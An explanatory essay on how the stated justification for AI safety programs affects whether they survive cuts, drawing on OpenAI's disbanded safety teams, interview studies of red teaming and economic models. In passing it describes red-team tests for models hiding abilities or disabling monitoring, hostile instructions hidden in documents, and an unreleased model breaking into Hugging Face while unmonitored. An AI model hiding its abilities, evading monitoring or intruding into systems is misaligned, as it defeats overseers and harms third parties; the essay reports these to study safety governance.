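# How the reasons given for AI safety work affect which work survives

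## What counts as safety work, a reason for it, and its survival

AI safety work is research, testing, policy or engineering meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ staff to do it. Some study whether a model could help an attacker build a weapon. Others check models for answers that would hurt a distressed teenager, or write the rules on when a model may go on sale.

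Safety work costs money that the company could spend on something else, so somebody has to give a reason for it. The usual reasons are that AI could cause a catastrophe, that a product hurts people, that the company could end up in court, and that customers want systems that work. It is an open question whether the choice of reason affects what happens to the work when leaders later change their minds about how capable AI will become or what the company should sell. Companies have closed well-known teams with quite different purposes, including Microsoft's ethics and society team, which dealt with harm from products, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which prepared for AI far more capable than people.

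### What safety staff do, and who decides

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research institute GovAI in August 2026, gives a rough inventory of the technical work against the worst kinds of misuse. Developers filter the data a model learns from, adjust its behaviour with further training, monitor how people use it, restrict who gets access, and test it before release. Safety staff also decide in advance what would count as a bad test result. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head of preparedness job OpenAI advertised in December 2025 included developing threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), testing capabilities, setting risk thresholds, and deciding when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

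To do any of this, safety staff depend on other people for colleagues, computing power and, if their findings are to matter, the authority to delay a release. In August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. Software samples signals inside the model at every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing that a run needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had earlier decided where to put safety resources based on what it believed a model could do. It had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, it had underestimated the model's abilities.

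At OpenAI, the people with authority rank some way above those who run the tests. The company's policy on severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it said in August 2026 it was rewriting. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and finds the resources for safeguards. The chief executive can also decide without the group.

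A committee of the board can reverse that decision. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt a release over anything from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that damages people's mental health. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed that the committee's chair would leave the for-profit company's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticized the restructuring, adds that directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. Read strictly, that rule leaves little room at board level for the argument that testing saves money, though the argument can still persuade the executives who set budgets.

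Other companies involve different people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, covers one developer whose governance board consists of two senior officers for responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. That board would presumably be more receptive to a case for safety work based on legal exposure than a group of research scientists would be.

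### Four reasons for paying

A program is safety work with its own staff, budget or mandate, whether or not it forms a separate team. Its justification is the reason that someone gives to the people who control those resources. Four are common:

- Catastrophic-risk justification: the company needs the work because future or current AI could cause mass harm or escape human control.
- Product-harm justification: the company needs the work because a product now in use, or about to be, hurts users or others.
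- Liability justification: the company needs the work because courts or regulators could otherwise make it pay, or bar it from selling.
- Reliability justification: the company needs the work because customers want systems that do what they ask, consistently.

Governments often use a fifth, the security justification, under which a state needs the work to protect itself against attack, crime or rival powers.

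Staff may have motives other than the reason their work was approved. An engineer who joined a company out of fear of human extinction may spend years on a program that the finance chief approved to reduce customer complaints. The program's justification is then reliability, and it is more at risk if the finance chief's view of customers changes than if the engineer's view of extinction does.

Public relations is harder to separate out, because outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to publish. Some published documents do show which reason governs which piece of work. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. The new policy sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and the legal department oversees changes to it. The two policies overlap a good deal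 but set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new policy also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

They also cover different risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The 2026 document, which OpenAI keeps for regulators, covers the subject again. One of its four risks is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

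### Red teaming under each defence

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. The practice began in military exercises, where one group played the enemy, and both of OpenAI's policies use it. Suppose the head of a red team at a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has to defend the team's budget. Different justifications would commit the team to somewhat different attacks, and different news would undermine each one.

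| Justification | The case for the budget | What the team tests | News that would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk | The next model could help someone make a pathogen, or evade its controls | Whether a novice gets usable help with a weapon; whether the model hides abilities or disables monitoring | Leaders decide that progress has stalled; trials find that models add little to a novice's abilities |
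| Product-harm | People in distress already talk to the chatbot | Long conversations about self-harm, false medical advice, abuse aimed at particular groups | The company drops the consumer product and sells only to businesses |
| Liability | A family could sue, or a regulator could fine the company | The specific harms named in statutes and lawsuits, with a record of each test | A court dismisses the leading case; a legislature repeals the law |
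| Reliability | Business customers leave when the system fails | Odd inputs, heavy traffic, hostile instructions hidden in ordinary documents | Customers renew their contracts despite the failures |

Some attacks matter whatever the reason for the safety work. For example, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals concerns a biosecurity specialist, a company lawyer and a corporate customer alike. But much of the other work done for one reason does not serve the others. A model that gives a competent chemist accurate instructions for a nerve agent is working well by the standard of reliability. A lawyer may want proof that the team ran a reasonable set of tests, which is a different aim from finding faults that nobody had thought of.

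News can also strengthen the case for safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. After that, a red team justified by catastrophic risk would have had little trouble defending its budget.

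OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements, which could mean lowering them, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are strict on paper, but a red team justified only by this framework is still vulnerable to the actions of companies it can't influence. Fragility here means how easily leaders cut a program when one belief or strategy changes.

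### How organizations run red teams

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. They found participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them for further names. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The group included employees of technology companies, contractors, university researchers and an outside expert on a government project, and more than half had under a year's experience. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Interviews with a small group recruited this way can show how a red team loses an argument, but not how often it happens or whether it happens the same way in California.

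Red teaming mostly happened late in development. Eleven participants said it came after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor's team attacked an AI weather-forecasting system. The team's fake disaster warnings amused the managers, who considered using them for social media promotion. Then the team got into the system behind the forecasts and paused its weather sensors, which exposed a design flaw that the defending engineers could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. By the fifth day of another test, a participant's boss had hinted that the defenders should win.

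Three of the four justifications appear in these accounts, although Ren and colleagues do not sort them this way. Liability is the plainest. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and another's team at a social media company divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that regulators would go after the worst offender, so the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant. A team testing a therapy chatbot was concerned with product harm, and brought in a human counsellor when a test user showed signs of distress. Another team tested the reliability of an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. They flooded it with users and weakened its network connection, and at first the results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements.

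No participant named catastrophic risk as a field of work, and the researchers left out red teaming that did not involve harm to users. Their study therefore does not compare red teams motivated by fear of catastrophe with other red teams. It does show that the reason for a test can limit what the test covers. When the aim was to satisfy a regulator, teams tested nothing beyond the regulator's list.

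It also shows how few resources red teams can have. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

### What it means for a program to survive

The survival of a safety program has four parts, each of which may or may not continue after a change: the named team, its task, its resources, and its authority to delay a release. A single yes or no on whether the program "still exists" would miss cases like the team that attacked the weather system, which had members and a task but still lost the argument.

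In one version of the invented chatbot company example, the red team has twelve members and a new head of research dissolves it. Ten members move into the groups that train the model and build the product, which is known as embedding, and two resign. The company still runs the same attacks before every release, with the same computing power. The team is gone, but the task and most of the resources remain. The team's authority survives if any of the ten can still delay a launch.

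In the other version, the team keeps three parts of survival (its name, its twelve members and its budget) but loses its authority. The chief executive now sets the launch date before testing begins and reads the red team's report afterwards. Scholars of organizations would call this decoupling, a gap between an organization's stated policy and what it does. A newspaper would probably report the first change as the end of the red team and never hear of the second.

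A safety program can keep its funding and still shrink relative to what it has to check. This happens if the red team's computing budget stays flat while the company triples the computing it uses for new models.

### Why reorganizations are hard to read

Leaders usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell why they reorganized safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this but did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the work. In the same months, executives were leaving, the company was preparing to go public, and the chief executive had told staff to cut back on side projects. Any of these could explain a reorganization even if no one at the top had changed their mind about catastrophic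 risk.

Layoffs and mergers raise the same difficulty. A company that lays off a tenth of its staff will lose some safety staff, and a company that merges two laboratories will have two red teams. Departures are also hard to interpret. A team may fall apart because its head left, or the head may have left because the team had stopped getting computing power months before.

Programs with different justifications also differ in other ways. A team that exists to prevent catastrophe is more likely to ask for a delayed launch and a large share of the computing power. If leaders close it, they may be reacting to the cost and delays, and might have closed an equally obstructive team of product testers too. The managers of the weather system could stop the attacks without a theory of AI risk.

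A collection of press reports will contain too many closures. The closure of a famous team makes news, and people who resign in protest give interviews, but a red team that gets the same budget for the fourth year running gets no coverage. Closures of catastrophic-risk teams are probably especially overrepresented, because they make better headlines. A fair count would start from a list of programs drawn up before anyone knew which would survive, including those unlikely to make the news.

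Suppose a company has two red teams of similar size, cost and power to delay a launch, one justified by catastrophic risk and the other by liability. Leaders conclude that AI progress has stalled, so they cut the first team and keep the second. Later, a court throws out the lawsuit that had worried them, and the second team shrinks too. This would be good evidence that the justification mattered, because each cut follows news that weakens that team's justification. Layoffs or a new boss could hardly produce that pattern. Real companies seldom offer such a clean comparison, so budget papers, board minutes and sworn testimony are very important, especially if they record a leader's reasons before the cut. If these records showed that leaders cut whichever program was most expensive or delayed the most launches, regardless of the reason its managers gave for it, the justification would have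 made little difference.

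## Why the stated reason might decide what is cut

The argument that justifications matter runs as follows:

1. Safety programs compete with other work, and with each other, for staff, money and computing power.
2. Leaders pay for a program partly because they accept the reason its managers give for it.
3. Different justifications depend on different beliefs about AI, the law, customers and rivals.
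4. Leaders who give up one belief will therefore tend to cut the programs that depend on it and spare the rest.

The competition is easiest to see in computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded what the company had, so a chip running a safety experiment is unavailable to paying customers. Anthropic estimated, from rough labels that staff put on their own work, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026.

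The second premise is much easier to doubt. If leaders choose what to cut on other grounds and come up with the reasons afterwards, the conclusion does not follow, even if the other premises are true.

### The beliefs behind each justification

A leader who accepts a justification has usually accepted several beliefs, and may reject the justification after ceasing to believe any one of them.

- **Catastrophic-risk:** AI is or soon will be capable of mass harm; the company's own models could cause it; and work done now would make it less likely.
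- **Product-harm:** the product hurts people often enough, or badly enough, for the company to care; testers can find the problems before release; and the company can afford to wait while they look.
- **Liability:** a court or regulator could hold the company responsible; the penalty would be large compared with the cost of testing; and a record of careful testing would reduce it.
- **Reliability:** customers notice failures, blame the system for them, and would pay more or stay longer if there were fewer.

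Some of leaders' beliefs support more than one program. Every justification depends on leaders thinking the work is effective. Any team with the authority to delay a release also depends on them thinking a delay is acceptable, whatever the team is looking for.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented chatbot company has four safety teams, each with a different justification. Each team costs $20 million a year, and the chief executive keeps a team if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. All the numbers are made up.

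| Justification | Benefit at first | News | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk | 5% chance × loss of 10,000 × a tenth of the risk removed = 50 | Leaders now put the chance at 1% | 10, so the team goes |
| Product-harm | 40 incidents × cost of 2 each × half prevented = 40 | A race with a rival makes delay cost 30 more | 40 − 30 = 10, so the team goes |
| Liability | 20% chance × loss of 500 × three tenths of the risk removed = 30 | A new law shields companies from half the loss | 15, so the team goes |
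| Reliability | 25 from the half of the work that customers notice, nothing from the other half | The finance chief prices each half separately | 25 from one half and nothing from the other, so half the team goes |

The reliability team loses staff even though no one has changed their mind about AI. The whole team earns 25 and costs 20, so it is worth keeping. But each half costs 10, so the company does better by keeping only the half that customers notice.

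Whether the other teams survive depends on how far a belief has to move. The catastrophe team breaks even when leaders put the chance at 2%, which is close to 5% given that estimates of AI risk vary widely and are hard to check. The liability team survives until the chance of a loss falls to about 13%, or until a law removes more than a third of the exposure. Lawyers can argue about those figures too, but they can draw on past cases and the text of a statute.

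The example also shows a weakness in the argument. When leaders lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the other three teams keep their full value, as the argument predicts. But when leaders learn that a race has made delay expensive, every team that can delay a launch is at risk. If the catastrophe and liability teams can also delay launches, and a delay costs 30 for them as well, the catastrophe team only just breaks even and the liability team is worth nothing even before staff costs.

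The chief executive could also respond to the race by keeping the product-harm team but taking away its authority to delay a release. Suppose the team then prevents three tenths of the incidents instead of half. Its benefit falls from 40 to 24, but the cost of delay disappears. Since 24 is still more than 20, the team would survive without that authority.

A team can also have more than one justification. After the bad news, the catastrophe case is worth 10 and the liability case 15, so neither is enough to fund a team alone. A single team that did both jobs at a cost of 20 would be worth 25 and survive. However, the same tests would have to serve both purposes, and in red teaming they only partly do. Having a second justification available still gives managers a motive for relabelling, which means keeping a program while changing its justification.

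### What the arithmetic leaves out

Few executives decide by multiplying probabilities by losses. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of managers and concluded that they are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely an outcome is. Managers pay much more attention to critical performance targets, and they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Such a chief executive might not react when an adviser lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, but might cut the catastrophe team in a quarter when revenue falls short. The stated reason for the work could still matter, since a missed revenue target draws attention to work that brings in revenue. But the cut would follow poor sales rather than a change of belief about AI.

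The example also treats the beliefs as independent, though a change in one can change another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that each choose a speed of development, from a complete pause to a race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology passes safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, reports that in a model of this kind a permanent race can continue if the risk is low but not if it is high. Leaders who decide that catastrophe is unlikely may therefore also decide to race. At the chatbot company, that would endanger the product-harm team, even though nobody had changed their mind about harm from products.

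Beliefs about rivals may be especially hard to keep steady. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to copy their opponent's choice from the previous round, and they took more risks when they fell behind. States may behave similarly. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, points out that standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up.

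Finally, in the example one person decides whether to keep or cut a team. Real leaders disagree, and they can also shrink a team, move its members into other teams or deny it computing power. Some also fund safety work because they think it is right, whether or not it helps the business.

### Models of the choice

Gan's paper, dated November 2026, models a different decision, though its title suggests it might cover this one. In the model, a regulator divides one company's computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and service to customers. The company carries out the regulator's instructions and "has no private objective". No executive has to be persuaded, so the reasons people give make no difference.

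The regulator tries to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance in capability is delayed (at most 12 months). Gan starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At that split, AI goes from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the timing and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as what follows from that group's judgments.

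Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger, with diminishing returns. When safety has its starting 5% share of computing power, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, because staff learn from models already in use. Doubling that share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The main result is about whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety work. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but delays both better models and the computing power that the research will release when it finishes. In Gan's baseline, the computing power should come from customers alone if they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once capability research finishes. If they would receive less, capability research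 should give up some too.

The answer also depends on what share of computing research already uses. If the share is above about 64%, the computing for extra safety work should come from research, no matter what customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability research to make room for extra safety work, although the 73% also includes free users and some safety work.

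If customers give up 11.5% of their service, that can allow a constant safety share of nearly 15%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The chance falls further, to 51%, if the regulator schedules more of that sacrifice early.

The 63.5% threshold stays the same whether the starting chance of catastrophe is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, because a smaller danger reduces the benefit from both sources of computing power in the same proportion. This is weak evidence against the argument about beliefs, because Gan sets the size of the customers' sacrifice in advance, and at a real company leaders reconsider that sacrifice when they become less worried. The result suggests, if anything, that a program is safer from changes of opinion once someone has fixed its share of resources. Few outside rules fix such a share. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which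 six AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to monitor their models, sets aside no computing power for safety research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the decision at issue, because in its model the companies themselves divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but leaves less for safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. This supports the idea that competition threatens safety budgets, but the model has only one kind of safety spending, so it can't show whether a company would cut its catastrophe team before the team that runs tests for its lawyers.

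### Are the reasons only decoration?

Sociologists have long doubted that organizations do things for the reasons they give. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organizations set up departments and rules because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as proper. A company with the expected departments looks responsible, which brings it money and protects it from criticism, whether or not the departments improve its work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps a company avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule. They described safety departments in similar terms.

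Rules that an organization adopts for appearance often interfere with its daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations deal with this by decoupling their official structure from what people actually do. Managers keep goals vague, inspect as little as possible and trust professionals to do their work. They wrote that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. An AI company might likewise have a red team because serious AI companies have one, and avoid asking how many dangerous faults it finds.

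Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described organizations, universities in particular, as places where people have "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". On this view, an executive first wants to close or keep a team, and then picks whichever reason is available. For example, a slowdown in AI progress would be an excuse for a cut the executive had wanted for a year.

This is a serious objection to the second premise, but Meyer and Rowan did not think all reasons were equally useful. They expected organizations that depend on being evaluated to survive less often than those that law and custom have made normal. If the same holds for programs inside a company, a liability team should last longer than a reliability team, because customers can see whether a product works, while a court may be satisfied if the company took the usual precautions. The stated reason would then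 affect survival even if nobody at the company believed it.

In that case, little more than the program's name and budget may survive. A legal department needs evidence that testing took place, and a team can supply it by running the same list of keywords every month. Decoupled programs can still do real work, though. Meyer and Rowan thought that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes, and they refused to call the arrangement a fraud. Their paper offers a theory and suggestions for research, drawn mainly from institutions such as schools and hospitals, so applying it to AI companies requires separate evidence.

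Budgets can help distinguish the two accounts. If the stated reasons are only for show, a company would respond to bad news about its justification by rewording its website, while keeping the team's staff and computing power about the same. If leaders act on the reasons, they would also cut staff and computing power soon after the news.

### The power of a patron

A program may also survive because someone important wants it to. In a classic study of one university's budget, Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) measured departments' power by interviewing their heads and counting their seats on major committees. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after adjusting for workload, national rank and number of faculty. The more powerful a department was, the less its resources depended on its workload and how many students wanted its courses.

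Patrons seem to matter most when resources are scarce. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) found the clearest signs of coalition politics in university budgets when resources were relatively scarce. Power also affects decisions that organizations present as technical. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* used six years of data and found that formal job evaluations were "highly susceptible" to the power of the department and of the position itself.

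At the chatbot company, a co-founder who cares about catastrophic risk might protect that team just as firmly whether the estimated risk is 1% or 5%. When the co-founder leaves, the company cuts the team, although nobody's estimate has changed. Someone looking back could easily conclude that people had stopped believing in the risk, especially if the new executive is less worried about AI.

Patronage and justification are hard to separate completely. Patrons have their own reasons for supporting a team, but they also need reasons that colleagues will accept. A patron with a weak argument has to use more influence to win the same budget. The university studies are consistent with both explanations, because a department's power can predict its share of the money even if other factors do too. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when a patron stays while the justification weakens, or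 leaves while it remains strong. If the program survives whenever the patron stays and ends whenever the patron leaves, the argument about beliefs is probably wrong.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Another objection is that, even if leaders do weigh costs and benefits, the example assumes too small a loss. The catastrophe team is vulnerable to cuts because the loss is set at 10,000. If the loss were 100,000, the team would be worth 100 at a 1% chance of catastrophe, five times its cost, and it would be worth keeping until leaders' estimate fell below 0.2%. Since a real catastrophe could kill millions of people, a change in their estimate should hardly affect whether they keep the team.

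Economists have made a similar case for society as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones then multiplies three quantities to get a rough minimum for the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

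effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The effectiveness figure means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In Jones's fuller model, the best level of spending is much higher. It is 15.8% of national output if the risk over the next decade is 1% and spending could remove half of it, and still 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. None of these calculations counts benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

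These calculations are about what a society should spend. A company's calculation is different because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If the chatbot company is worth 10,000, its owners lose at most 10,000, whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a billion. The rest of the harm falls on people outside the company, and it affects the company's decision only if its leaders care about those people or the law makes the company pay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats harm to others as one of three sources of pressure to race, along with impatience and the contest itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. In that situation, a huge possible loss does not protect safety budgets.

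Jones's figures also show that a program can survive a change of belief and still lose much of its funding. When the risk halves, the best level of spending falls by nearly half. A safety team cut by a similar proportion would keep its name and its task but have about half the people.

Leaders can also stop believing that the work helps much while still fearing the danger. In Jones's model, the cases in which society should spend nothing mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Suppose the chatbot company's chief executive still puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but decides that the team removes only a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth. The team's benefit falls from 50 to 5. It would have fallen only to 10 if the executive had lowered the chance to 1% and still believed that the team removed a tenth of the risk.

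## OpenAI's catastrophic-risk teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has set up several teams to prepare for very advanced AI and has since closed most of them. It closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment between May 2024 and February 2026. In the summer of 2026 it reorganized a fourth team, Preparedness, and it disputes a report that it closed that one too. Its leaders often spoke publicly during these years about how dangerous they thought AI was, so we can check whether the closures followed a loss of belief in the danger.

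### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) justified the work solely by catastrophic risk. It argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. Existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, and would fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad. OpenAI described the team's work as separate from that of existing staff, who made ChatGPT safer and dealt with misuse, bias and disinformation. The team therefore started without a second justification based on product harms or reliability.

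The team had four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a huge scale to do the remaining research. To get there, the team would use AI to help people check the work of other AI systems, and search automatically for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

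OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being computing power. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody ever told the team how to calculate that share. One of Kahn's sources could think of several readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. In its first year the team might then have expected:

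- 20 units, if the promise meant 20% in each of the four years;
- 5 units, if it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%;
- 1 or 2 units, if most of the computing was to come in the fourth year.

The team lasted about ten months, so only the first year's share of the computing mattered. Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team received nothing close to 20%. OpenAI broke its promise on the most generous reading of it, but the least generous reading would have allowed the company to close the team before most of the computing was due.

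The promise also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised computing would be 2% of it. OpenAI had also committed the computing to a problem rather than to a team. It called Superalignment its main bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike likewise described the promise as one to the wider effort. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' alignment research towards the 20%, before and after the Superalignment team closed.

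In practice, the team competed for computing power like any other group. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's extra requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power limited its work on more ambitious ideas. The sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

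In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and delivered the news. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting computing power, because Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments over it. Another source disagreed and said the problems had been there from the start.

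Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism that Goldman and Kahn (2024) used in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike added that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do.

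Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach with much more weight on testing models already in development, and less on theoretical methods for controlling more powerful models later. OpenAI continued alignment research but no longer had a team dedicated to solving the problem of superintelligence by mid-2027.

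### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the team as working on policies to help both the company and society. Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Policy advice needs few chips, so a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be why OpenAI closed it.

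When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and he gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. A company can easily fund a team that produces warnings, but those warnings can embarrass it. Neither account establishes that OpenAI closed AGI Readiness for this reason, and the team might have survived if Brundage, its leader, had stayed.

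Mission Alignment is harder to classify because accounts of its purpose differ. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Other press coverage described it as a team for safe and trustworthy AI, which would make its closure a cut to safety work.

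The name "Mission Alignment" can be confusing because researchers use "alignment" for the technical problem that Superalignment worked on, while aligning a company with its mission doesn't require any experiments. The Next Web left Mission Alignment out when it counted the safety structures that OpenAI had dismantled. If Platformer's description is right, the team mainly did communications, and its closure is weak evidence about how safety programs fare. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026.

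### The 2026 reorganization

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over for the time being. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

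Heidecke's responsibilities had included testing for potentially dangerous abilities, which the Preparedness team also did. That team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It worked under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, according to a progress update that OpenAI (2025) prepared for a summit in Paris.

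The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks now had separate owners, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. On this account, no single team was still looking at all the risks together.

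OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain as head of safety. By this account, OpenAI had changed only how it divided the work, and one person still oversaw all the risks. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

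Both sides mostly agree on who does what, but they disagree about whether several specialists with the same boss are a team. It matters more whether those specialists have enough staff and can stop a launch, and neither account gives much detail about this.

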